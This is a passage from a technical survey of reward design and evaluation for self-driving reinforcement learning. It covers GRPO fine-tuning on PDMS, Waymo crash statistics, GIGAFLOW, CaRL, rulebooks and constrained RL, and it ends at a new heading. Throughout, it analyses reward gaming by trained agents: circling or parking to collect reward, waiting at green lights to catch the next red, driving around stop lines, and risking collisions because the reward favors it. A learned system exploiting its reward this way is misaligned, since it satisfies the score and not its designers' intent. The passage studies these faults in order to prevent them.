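This measure correlates well with closed-loop driving among planners that existing methods produced. That correlation can mean little once a planner is optimised with the measure as its reward, as the blocked on-ramp showed.

Many recent driving systems are vision-language-action models, which are models trained on images and text, then adapted to output a driving plan. They first learn to imitate recorded drives and are then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, commonly with an algorithm called GRPO. In GRPO, the model produces a group of plans for the same scene, a scorer rates each one, and training makes the better-than-average plans more likely. *NoRD* (2026) describes one such model, whose reward includes the PDM score itself. This training differs from learning from scratch in simulation because each episode is a single four-second plan.

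Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, ran the same tests on ten families of these models. Reinforcement learning raised PDMS every time: from 86.4 to 90.7 for the smaller ReCogDrive model, from 88.0 to 90.5 for Qwen-Drive, and from 76.6 to 85.8 for NoRD. In the ReCogDrive models, most of the gain came from staying on the drivable area and making more progress, and over half of the gain came from scenes that had previously scored zero.

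Extended comfort, which the reward leaves out, fell from above 85 to 27.5 and 21.5 in two pairs of ReCogDrive models, and from 63.7 to 19.7 in Qwen-Drive. As a result, their EPDMS dropped by 3.8 to 6.1 points while their PDMS rose. NoRD lost only 1.9 points in extended comfort.

The weights explain the size of the drop. Extended comfort counts for 2 parts in 16 of the EPDMS average, so a 58-point loss there lowers the overall score by about 7 points, more than the models gained on PDMS. The drop is probably a side effect and not a loophole, since inconsistent plans earn no extra reward. The scorer rates each plan separately, so a model loses no points if it plans to pass a cyclist on the left and half a second later plans to wait behind. Fu and colleagues suggest adding extended comfort to the reward, which would likely fix this fault but not those involving other outcomes the formula omits.

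Another side effect of ordinary GRPO was that it undid part of the model's protection against blurred camera images. They had first trained the model on both clear and degraded images, so that blur hardly affected it. After GRPO, the model kept up its progress on blurred images but lost some of its safety margin and caused more collisions, though each change was under one point. Their best model, DriveBase+, learned to handle degraded images more thoroughly before GRPO and reached a PDMS of 91.3.

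There is also evidence that training on PDMS improves driving in general. *DriveReward* (2026) trained a model to predict the score from a scene and a plan, then used its predictions as the reward for a policy on Bench2Drive. The policy's closed-loop driving score rose from 40.2 to 51.4, although the reward model had not been trained on data from that benchmark. An agent that had only learned the quirks of NAVSIM's scorer would be unlikely to improve that much on another benchmark.

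Small differences in PDMS deserve less trust. Some teams let a model produce six plans and report the one that scores best against the recorded outcome, which a car on the road could not know. Fu and colleagues found that this adds between 0.9 and 1.3 points, while only 0.83 points separated the best earlier method from the fifth best. Similar plans can get very different scores, because a few centimetres can decide whether a plan counts as leaving the road. In one of Fu and colleagues' models, about 42 per cent of the gain came from the 1.2 per cent of scenes in which the plans were never more than a metre apart but their scores differed by at least 50 points.

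*When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) examines the more basic question of whether NAVSIM's score retains the information about other road users that these planners are meant to act on. If it doesn't, neither better training nor more careful reporting would help.

### Disengagements and crashes per mile

Companies that test cars on public roads often report disengagements per mile. A disengagement occurs when the safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. The rate depends on the safety driver as well as the car, because a nervous driver takes over in situations the car would have handled. A harmless takeover also counts the same as one that prevented a death. Most importantly, the rate depends on where the car goes, so a company can lower it by testing on quiet, familiar streets or, in the extreme case, by having the car circle one empty block all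 day.

Once a company removes the safety driver, there is nobody in the car to disengage the automated driving system. Remote staff can still step in when a driverless car has a problem, as Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), a report for Fortune.

Crashes per mile come much closer to what the public cares about, and the robotaxi company Waymo has a strong record. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, it reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering roughly 50 million miles, counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis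 crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The advantage varies a great deal between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the institute's figures as 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. If human drivers crashed equally often in Phoenix and San Francisco, a fleet that split its miles evenly between the two would have about 56 per cent fewer crashes than people. Driving nine-tenths of those miles in Phoenix would raise this to 72 per cent without any change to the cars.

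Fatal crashes are the hardest to measure because they are the rarest. At the AAA Foundation's rate for drivers in their fifties, 270 million miles would result in three or four, too few for a confident comparison. Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of those miles are weak evidence about the cars now on the road.

A crash rate also leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so these incidents add no crashes to its record, and the extra miles can even lower its crash rate slightly.

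On November 11, however, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year. Similar incidents had led to restrictions in May, and Waymo's corrections had not kept the cars out of construction zones. Its cars still give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it can't show that with uneventful miles elsewhere, however many its cars drive.

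## Hand-written rewards in large-scale simulation, 2022 to 2026

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Waymo researchers Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated car with a reward that penalised it for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, but ignored speed and progress. Circling in an empty car park, staying parked and driving perfectly to the destination would all have earned zero, the highest possible return. The reward for the small robot car that circled in its builder's apartment produced the same kind of tie.

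Lu and colleagues broke the tie by also training the policy to imitate human drivers. Training maximised the sum of two terms:

average return + λ × average log-probability of the human's action

The second term uses more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. It measures how likely the policy was to do what the human did at each recorded moment, and λ sets how much this counts. A moment contributes −0.7 if the policy gives the human's action a probability of one half, and −6.9 if the probability is one in a thousand because the policy favors turning the wheel as far as it will go. A policy that circled or stayed parked on ordinary streets would accumulate a large penalty across the data.

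The imitation term works mainly by making the car unlikely to start circling. It covers only situations like those in the recordings, so it would do little to correct a car already circling where nobody had driven, and that car would still get a perfect safety reward.

The table compares four policies trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes. A failure means that the vehicle collides or leaves the road within a ten-second scene.

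| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded actions | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitating in closed loop | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Safety reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Safety reward and imitation | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combination failed 38 per cent less often than the better imitation method. Over all scenes it did no better, which suggests that the reward helps mostly where human examples are scarce.

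*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the car trained on safety alone moved because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and would have run into it if it stood still. If the other vehicles had reacted to it, standing still would have been the best policy. The car also swerved and accelerated abruptly, since nothing in its reward discouraged either.

Even with imitation, the car covered only 88 per cent of the human's distance. A small progress reward made up much of the shortfall with little loss of safety, but a large one made the car drive worse. Later systems dropped the human examples and relied on the reward alone to make the car progress.

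### GIGAFLOW's nine terms

GIGAFLOW is a driving simulator from Apple, built for self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles and learn from meeting each other. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy in it without any human driving data. The reward adds up nine terms:

| Term | What it rewards or penalises |
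|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching each waypoint and the final destination |
| Collision | Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, with a larger penalty at high speed |
| Off-road | Leaving the road |
| Comfort | Accelerating too hard, or changing acceleration too abruptly |
| Lane | Pointing along the lane and staying near its centre |
| Velocity | Moving forward |
| Reverse | Reversing (a penalty) |
| Stop line | Crossing a stop line at a red light |
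| Time step | A small penalty at every step, except when the vehicle is stationary |

Each term has a weight. At the start of every episode, the simulator draws random weights for each agent and gives them to the policy as part of its input. One network therefore learns to drive under many different rewards, which is called a reward-conditioned policy. An agent with a low collision weight drives aggressively, and a few agents drive against the traffic. No agent can see another's weights, so each has to learn to cope with drivers it can't predict.

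After training, a designer can make the policy more cautious by changing its input, without retraining it. But someone still has to pick the weights, probably by trying several and seeing how the car drives.

Training used 38,400 simulated worlds at once, with up to 150 agents in each. The agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

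### What a lap earns under a GIGAFLOW-style reward

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), a group in Estonia, trained policies on a map of Tartu with a reward modelled on GIGAFLOW's. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* gives a formula for every term in that reward, which makes it possible to calculate the reward for a lap.

The car earns 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint. While it moves at 2.5 metres per second or more, it also earns 0.00025 × cos α every tenth of a second, where α is the angle between the car and the lane. If the car faces the wrong way, this velocity term is zero instead of negative. The Danish bicycle's reward had the same fault, which let the bicycle gain reward by circling.

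A separate alignment term makes up for it. When the car faces the wrong way, it loses w times the size of cos α, where w is a random weight between 0.000025 and 0.025. Over a full circle beside a straight lane, the forward-facing half and the backward-facing half each contribute an average of 1/π per step. (The alignment term also has a small bonus for facing along the lane, which cancels over a lap.) A lap of n steps therefore earns:

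n × (0.00025 − w) / π

An agent driving at 3.5 metres per second takes 9 seconds, or 90 steps, to complete a circle with a radius of 5 metres. That speed is low enough to avoid the comfort penalty.

| Alignment weight w | Points for one lap |
|---|---|
| 0.000025 (lowest) | +0.006 |
| 0.00025 | 0 |
| 0.025 (highest, used in testing) | −0.71 |

Only about one agent in 22 draws a weight low enough to earn anything from a lap, and the lane-centring term usually reduces the total further. Even with the most favourable draw, an agent would need about 39 laps, or nearly six minutes, to earn as much as it gets from one waypoint. The waypoints are about five seconds apart. Each gives its reward only once, unlike the boat's targets in the lagoon, so the agent has to keep moving along its route to collect more.

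Parking earns slightly more than circling. At the highest weights, a car stopped in the middle of its lane and aligned with it collects about 0.013 points every five seconds, only a twentieth of the reward for reaching a waypoint. GIGAFLOW's own reward also seems to favour parking over circling, because its time penalty applies only to moving vehicles.

The GIGAFLOW policy drives round the block when its goal is behind it and oncoming traffic prevents a three-point turn. This loop is a sensible route, and the agent earns its reward for reaching the goal rather than for circling.

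### Benchmark results and long training

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks. It averaged 94.7 on three sets of CARLA routes and scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, where the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scores 92.1. On Waymax, a simulator that uses scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, it scored 99.16, slightly above the 99.07 that Sisask and colleagues list as the maximum score for replaying the human drivers.

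The policy had not trained on any of the benchmarks, but its training maps were stretched and reflected versions of CARLA's towns, so CARLA was a weaker test of how it handled unfamiliar roads than the other two. The Waymax score is an unofficial composite that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised.

In a separate test, the policy drove an average of over 3 million kilometres between incidents. The paper compares this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, but the comparison favours the policy because every other vehicle was a copy of it, with reward weights chosen for safety. When driving among the benchmark's own traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short Waymax scenes. The team watched all 187 and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with a collision.

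Some of the policy's abilities appeared only after long training. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, only the cars on the right got through, and after 100 billion, all of them did. The reward formula was the same throughout, so the early crashes came from incomplete learning. A designer who had stopped at a billion steps might have added a merging bonus that the policy did not need.

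Discounting can give an agent a reason to run red lights, a fault that more training would not have fixed. At a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a five-second wait at a red light cuts the value of all later rewards by 39 per cent, so an agent may do better by running the light and accepting the penalty. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked around this by keeping red lights to ten seconds or less in training. The policy still waited at the longer lights in the benchmarks, which they attribute to its reactive nature. It apparently learned to stop at red lights without working out how long each one would last.

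### Driving round the stop line

The Tartu policies did much worse than GIGAFLOW in CARLA. The one that was better at avoiding collisions scored 29, 17 and 23 on the three sets of routes, while GIGAFLOW scored 93, 99 and 92. Sisask and colleagues used networks a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and far less simulated driving, and did not train on CARLA's maps. That probably explains many of the wrong turns and the cars that got stuck in tight bends. The same policy collided with other vehicles about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did.

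Some of the other faults came from the reward. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalises the agent for crossing the line on red. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues examined, the car pulled into the oncoming lane and drove round the line. With their test weights, the agent loses 1 point for crossing the line and up to 0.025 points per step for facing the wrong way, so it loses fewer points by taking a detour of less than four seconds. The researchers propose penalising any car that drives through the junction while its light is red.

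Most of the remaining violations occurred because the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as an offence and the training simulator did not. Sisask and colleagues could not explain why GIGAFLOW ran so few red lights, since as far as they knew it modelled them in much the same way.

They also checked whether the random weights produced different kinds of driver. Vehicles with a collision weight below 0.1 made up a tenth of the traffic, so about 19 per cent of random pairs would include at least one, but 49 per cent of collisions did. The weight for leaving the road made a difference only at very low values, and above 0.25 all the agents avoided the edge equally well.

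### A reward with three numbers

Most of GIGAFLOW's reward terms may be unnecessary when the destination is close. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used only three. An agent earns 1 point for getting within two metres of its goal, and loses 0.75 for each collision and 0.75 each time it leaves the road.

The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. Each lasts nine seconds, and an agent's goal is where the human driver ended up. Because every human got there in time, the goals should all be reachable. A sparse reward is also much easier to learn from in such short scenes than on a ten-minute drive, since even an unskilled agent sometimes arrives.

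Under this reward, an agent earns nothing for parking or for circling a car park, however fast it drives. It can't collect the goal reward twice, because the simulator removes the agent when it reaches the goal. Cornelisse and colleagues chose to remove agents because it is unclear what they should do after arriving, a question that comes up much more often in a nine-second scene than on a real journey.

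After a day of training on one graphics processor, the agents reached 99.8 per cent of their goals in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes. On average, 0.44 per cent of the agents in a scene collided and 0.31 per cent left the road. These figures include vehicles that start beside their goals and hardly have to move. On the training scenes, excluding these vehicles lowers the success rate to 99.4 per cent and raises the collision and off-road rates to 0.5 and 0.6 per cent. Leading models that imitate human traffic collide in 5 to 6 per cent of scenes.

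At least one agent failed in about 9 per cent of the test scenes, and the agents crashed roughly once every 30 minutes of driving. Many of the worst scenes had roundabouts, tight corners or heavy traffic. Agents also struggled when their goals were far away, because they tried to squeeze through gaps before time ran out.

The reward weights give agents a reason to risk a crash. An agent that waits behind an obstacle until the scene ends earns 0. An agent that tries to get through earns 1 if it arrives and loses 0.75 if a crash stops it, so trying has a higher expected reward than waiting when the crash risk is below 57 per cent. The episode continues after a crash, so an agent that scrapes another car once can still reach its goal and earn 0.25 in total.

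That would be a serious fault in the reward for a real car, but Cornelisse and colleagues were building simulated traffic for testing other self-driving systems, and a tester may want some drivers to take risks. They also wanted the agents to be reliable, though, and a larger collision penalty might have prevented some of the squeezing.

Other failures came from gaps in the training data. Fewer than 2 per cent of vehicles in the recordings make a U-turn or reverse. When the researchers placed goals behind the agents in 13 scenes, the success rate fell from 100 to 54 per cent. Fifteen minutes of further training on those scenes, with the same three-number reward, restored it to 100 per cent. The reward was therefore adequate for the manoeuvre, but this result does not show that the agents could turn round in other scenes.

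### CaRL and the case for a single reward

CaRL, from the University of Tübingen, has to follow routes of one to two kilometres, which is too far for a reward that comes only on arrival. Jaeger and colleagues reward it at each step for the percentage of the route it has just completed:

reward = route completed × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Each p is 1 unless the car commits a minor fault, such as speeding, which lowers it. A major fault, such as a collision, ends the episode. T is a final penalty of 1 point for a collision or running a red light, and zero otherwise.

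A lap of a car park completes none of the route, so it earns nothing. A whole route also contains only 100 points, so even if a simulator error let a car gain progress by circling, the car would run out of points to collect.

The reward's weakness is its small final penalty, T. Without discounting, a car that drives well for half the route and then crashes scores 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car scores 0. Knox and colleagues objected to this same ranking in CARLA's original reward. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that the car would not learn early in training to stay parked.

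### Do complex rewards hold back learning?

Jaeger and colleagues argue that rewards with many added terms can trap the learning algorithm, and that this problem gets worse as training is scaled up. Their main example is Roach, a CARLA system from 2021, whose reward compares the car's speed, position and heading with those that a hand-written planner would choose.

At a red light, the planner's chosen speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. Some Roach agents learned to keep waiting after the light turned green, because it would soon be red again. If the light is red 80 per cent of the time, a waiting car earns 80 per cent of the maximum speed reward with no risk of a crash. By the same arithmetic as for the circling car, with a γ of 0.99 and ten steps a second, driving on then earns more only if the car can average more than 40 seconds between crashes.

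For many agents, waiting was a stage in learning that ended once they could drive better. But fully trained agents still slowed down when approaching green lights. Jaeger and colleagues presume that these agents were trying to catch the next red light. If so, the reward also contributed to the behavior.

Jaeger and colleagues then trained agents with both rewards, using different mini-batch sizes. Mini-batch size is the number of recorded steps the algorithm averages over for each change to the network, and large mini-batches make it practical to learn from many simulators at once. The table gives the CARLA driving score.

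| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, the Roach agent stayed still on many routes, where it earned good rewards for position and heading. By the end of training, it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that averaging over more steps removes random variation that would otherwise move the policy away from poor behavior, but they did not test this separately.

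The collapse from 34 to 2 is evidence about only one complex reward. With each reward at its better mini-batch size, CaRL leads by 4 points, and Roach's scores varied by more than that between training runs. The simple reward's larger advantage is that it kept working as the team scaled up training. With 300 million steps of experience instead of 10 million, and a mini-batch of 16,384, CaRL's score rose from 31 to 64. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, but CaRL's 42-point lead also reflects 30 times as much experience and a wider view of the road. A rule-based planner with inside information about the test scenarios scored 73.

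GIGAFLOW is strong evidence against a general version of the claim, since its reward adds up nine terms and it trained successfully with batches of 256,000. Jaeger and colleagues reply that it needed a trillion steps, partly because it had to learn a policy for every combination of reward weights. Their best version of CaRL scored 93.1 on nuPlan after a billion steps, against GIGAFLOW's 93.8. But only CaRL had trained on nuPlan, and GIGAFLOW's simulator is so much faster that the two needed similar amounts of compute.

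The size of the extra terms may matter more than their number. Even at the highest weights in the Tartu version, the rewards for speed, heading and lane position make up less than a tenth of what a car earns by driving well, and the rest comes from waypoints. In Roach's reward, an agent could collect much of the total reward without going anywhere. This explanation fits all three systems, but nobody appears to have tested it by varying only the size of the terms.

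When Jaeger and colleagues moved CaRL to nuPlan, they added a small bonus to its reward for every step the car survives. Scenes in nuPlan always last 15 seconds, so without the bonus, a car that finished its route early could earn nothing more and had no incentive to avoid a crash. A circling or parked car would also collect the bonus, so the safeguard against circling now depends partly on the bonus being small and the scenes short.

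In CARLA, the trained policy's most common failures were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind by cars running red lights. The missed exits seem to result from giving the policy the planned route only inside junctions. The team did this so that it could choose its own lane elsewhere, but it became less reliable at taking the correct turn.

### Driving among people

Self-play can also teach a policy habits that work only among its own copies. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which a car on a side road should have given way to a car on a main road. None ended in a collision, but the main-road car yielded in 59 per cent of the encounters. Hiding the give-way lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one case. The cars had evidently found another way to decide who goes first, which works because the same policy drives both. A human driver on the side road, however,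 would expect the main-road car to keep going.

When a pedestrian walked over a crossing, the car stopped in 14 per cent of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent, and drove across in front in the other 15 per cent. The policy also tended to move into the lane for a left turn only one to three seconds before turning, which relies on other drivers to make room. The reward contains no term for courtesies such as stopping for pedestrians or changing lanes early. Sisask and colleagues would like to add one for giving way, but have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car has yielded.

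GIGAFLOW outscored several models that had learned from human data on a Waymo benchmark that measures how realistic simulated traffic is. *SPACeR* (2025) still treats the difference from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, because a policy that only maximises reward may be unpredictable and fail to coordinate with people. It therefore rewards agents for behaving as a large model of human driving would.

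Several systems from 2026 combine a hand-written reward with imitation, as Waymo did in 2022. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and relies entirely on an added imitation term for human-like behaviour. *TerraZero* (2026), which trains by self-play without demonstrations, argues that imitation keeps a policy from exploring beyond the recorded drives.

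In *PerlAD* (2026), the agent loses points in proportion to its distance from where the human driver was at the same moment. This encourages behaviour that is hard to write as a rule, such as slowing down for a stop sign. The distance is the L2 error again, and it does not distinguish harmless deviations from dangerous ones. The reward therefore needs a separate collision penalty of 30 points for hitting a vehicle and 50 for a pedestrian. The agent also loses 30 points for crossing a double solid line, so the two 30-point penalties alone give it no reason to cross the line to avoid hitting another vehicle.

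## Alternatives to a weighted sum of driving terms

Raising a single penalty would give *PerlAD*'s agent a reason to cross a solid line to avoid a crash. But in any weighted sum, a large enough gain on one term can offset a loss on another, and the designer has to find weights that work in every situation the car will meet. Researchers have instead tried ranking the objectives, capping the harm, inferring the reward from people, and having a language or vision model write or judge the reward.

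### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy specified what its cars should do. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by importance, each with a numerical measure of how badly a drive breaks it. For a speed-limit rule, for example, the measure is the number of seconds spent above the limit, so a car that has to speed will do so as briefly as it can.

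One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. A rulebook may leave some rules unranked against each other. If it ranks every rule above or below every other, the ranking of drives is lexicographic, meaning that a lower rule matters only when two drives tie on every rule above it.

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, there is a double line beside it, and a car is coming the other way. The planner considers three options for the next 20 seconds.

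| Plan | Collision risk | Seconds over the line | Metres of progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake at once | 2% | 3 | 0 |
| Let the other car pass, then overtake | 0 | 3 | 80 |
| Stay behind the lorry | 0 | 0 | 200 |

A weighted sum might deduct 1,000 points for a collision, 10 for each second over the line and 1 for each metre lost. The plans then lose 50, 110 and 200 points, so the car overtakes at once, taking a 2 per cent chance of a crash to save 80 metres. A collision penalty above 4,000 would prevent this, but the penalty would have to be larger if the queue of oncoming cars were longer.

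If the collision rule comes first, the car can't overtake right away, no matter how much progress that would gain. If progress comes second, the car waits and then overtakes, but if the rule against crossing the line comes second, it stays behind the lorry forever.

Ranking progress above the line doesn't fully solve this, because real risks are never exactly zero. If overtaking after the wait carries a collision risk of 0.0010 per cent and staying put carries 0.0009 per cent, the car stays put because the collision rule ranks first. Almost any movement adds a little risk, so a strict ranking can favour standing still nearly everywhere.

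Methods that rank objectives usually treat small differences as ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) does this for a car crossing junctions without traffic lights in CARLA. It ranks safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Its network predicts a range of possible returns for each action under each objective. If two actions differ on safety by no more than a set tolerance, the algorithm compares them on risk, and so on down the list.

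The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in success and the percentage that ended in a collision. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Weighted sum | Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | Ranked, tolerance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74 / 25 | 76 / 22 | 82 / 18 |
| 0.75 | 51 / 47 | 58 / 40 | 68 / 31 |
| 1.0 | 43 / 54 | 46 / 51 | 64 / 35 |

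In the densest traffic, the ranked agent with a tolerance of 0.2 completed 69 per cent of its route on average, compared with 56 per cent for the agent trained on the weighted sum. With a tolerance of 0.4, most of that benefit disappeared. Abouelazm and colleagues tested no tolerance below 0.2, so their results don't show how strict the ranking can get before the car stops moving.

The tolerance also brings back some of the trade-off that ranking was supposed to remove. It is measured in units of the spread in the network's own estimates, so a designer can't tell from it how much extra crash risk it allows in exchange for progress. Even the best agent crashed in over a third of its runs in dense traffic.

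Other learning methods enforce the order in stages. The algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) maximise the first reward, then maximise the second without giving up any of the first. *LexiSafe* (2026) learns from recorded data in phases. In one test, it first reduced crashes, then controlled speed, and finally raised the reward.

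Some new systems score actions against a list of traffic rules without ranking the rules. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) gives an action +1 for each relevant rule it satisfies and −1 for each it breaks, then averages the scores and adds a small bonus based on the share of rules satisfied. An action that runs a red light but satisfies three minor rules would average +0.5 before the bonus, which is a fairly good score. A separate penalty for departing from what an expert did may still discourage the action.

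Ranking rules by priority doesn't fix a badly chosen rule. If the lowest-priority rule in a rulebook rewards speed, a car circling in an empty car park satisfies the speed rule as well as possible without breaking any of the rules above it.

### Capping the crashes

Another approach keeps collisions out of the reward. The designer asks for as much progress as possible, on condition that the average number of collisions per drive stays below a cap, d. The most common way to train such an agent, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The agent maximises:

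progress − λ × (collisions − d)

For a fixed λ, this is just a weighted sum with a collision penalty of λ. The difference is that training sets the penalty. After each round, the algorithm updates it:

new λ = old λ + η × (collisions − d), but never below zero

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the cap is 0.02 collisions per drive and η is 100.

| Round | Collisions per drive | Change in λ | New λ |
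|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | +28 | 28 |
| 2 | 0.15 | +13 | 41 |
| 3 | 0.05 | +3 | 44 |
| 4 | 0.01 | −1 | 43 |

The penalty rises while the car's crash rate is above the cap and falls slightly once the rate drops below it. The designer chooses the maximum crash rate, which people can discuss, and no longer has to guess how many metres of progress a crash is worth.

Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CRLLK*, tried this on Duckietown, a platform for small robot cars. They rewarded forward distance and capped the average distance from the lane's centre at 5 centimetres and collisions at 0.02 per episode. They compared this method with ordinary training on a fixed reward, using a simulated small loop of road.

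| Method | Distance from lane centre | Collisions per episode | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward, discrete actions | 9.9 cm | 0.38 | 46.6 |
| Capped, discrete actions | 6.6 cm | 0.17 | 69.0 |
| Fixed reward, continuous actions | 10.4 cm | 0.34 | 51.3 |
| Capped, continuous actions | 3.1 cm | 0.05 | 62.4 |

The capped agents drove further and crashed less, but both exceeded the collision cap, the better one by a factor of 2.5 and the other by more than 8. Training toward the cap therefore did not guarantee that an agent would meet it. The averages also come from only two training runs per method.

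A collision cap doesn't discourage circling and can encourage it. In the earlier comparison of a road at 15 m/s with a circle at 12.5 m/s, a larger crash penalty made the circle more attractive, and λ acts as a crash penalty that rises automatically while the agent exceeds the cap. With a γ of 0.99, an agent that averages 100 seconds between crashes scores higher on the road only while λ is worth less than 125 metres of driving. If the agent can't yet drive the road safely enough to meet the cap, λ will keep rising past that point, and the agent can then meet the cap by circling, which avoids crashes altogether. The quantity to maximise must therefore be progress along a route, not distance driven.

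### Why an average cap allows disasters

An average can hide rare, severe events. Suppose the cap applies to average damage per drive. One car has a scrape that does 1 unit of damage in every 100 drives. Another has no scrapes, but has a crash that does 1,000 units of damage in every 100,000 drives. Both average 0.01 units per drive, so either both meet the cap or both exceed it. A cap on the number of collisions is worse still, since it would strongly favour the second car.

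*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) therefore caps the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst episodes. The choice of fraction matters:

| Drives included | Frequent scrapes | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Worst 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 0.1% | 1 | 10 |

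Looking at the worst 1 per cent of drives still doesn't separate the two cars. At 0.1 per cent the difference is clear, but the algorithm would need an enormous number of drives to estimate that difference, because the disaster happens once in 100,000 drives.

*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that two earlier methods that capped CVaR broke their constraints less often than methods that capped the average. But when Abouelazm and colleagues compared actions by CVaR instead of by their full range of predicted returns, success in the densest traffic fell from 46 to 22 per cent at the same tolerance. They used CVaR to rank actions, not as a cap, so the result is a reason for caution about estimating CVaR and doesn't test caps.

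An average over whole drives also lets a car offset danger at one junction with caution elsewhere. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes one remedy, which gives each state its own multiplier so that the penalty can rise only at the dangerous junction.

Caps can also conflict. In a toy experiment in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026), a car learned from expert drives under a cap on acceleration that also limited its braking. It obeyed the cap but hit more pedestrians than the expert had, because it couldn't brake hard enough. Someone has to decide which cap to relax, which again requires a ranking.

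### Penalising risk before the crash

If a reward penalises only collisions, an agent learns nothing from near misses. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for getting too close to other vehicles and obstacles. The distance at which the penalty applies depends on how far the car would travel before stopping if it accelerated for 0.3 seconds and then braked gently. With the paper's settings, a car approaching a stationary obstacle needs about 4 metres of clearance at 3 m/s and nearly 10 metres at 6 m/s.

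One approach keeps the weighted sum but takes the weights from a ranking of the terms, with each level counting a quarter as much as the one above. It puts progress on the same level as risk, because an agent may learn never to move if progress has the lowest weight.

Adding the risk penalty cut collisions from 35.5 to 19.6 per cent of runs at junctions with the lightest traffic tested, and from 62.7 to 38.8 per cent at those with the heaviest. But in the heaviest traffic the car left the road in 12.8 per cent of runs, up from zero, probably because swerving away from other vehicles also avoids the penalty.

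The paper opens with a car that hits an obstacle because waiting behind it would lose more points. The paper's own reward may still have this fault, depending again on the discount factor. Under the published weights, a stationary car loses an eighth of a point per step for being below its desired speed, and the gentlest collision loses 25 points. Without discounting, a car facing a wait of more than 200 steps would lose fewer points by creeping forward and hitting the obstacle. With a γ of 0.99, even waiting for ever would lose only 12.5 points, so waiting would be better than colliding.

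### Learning the reward from people

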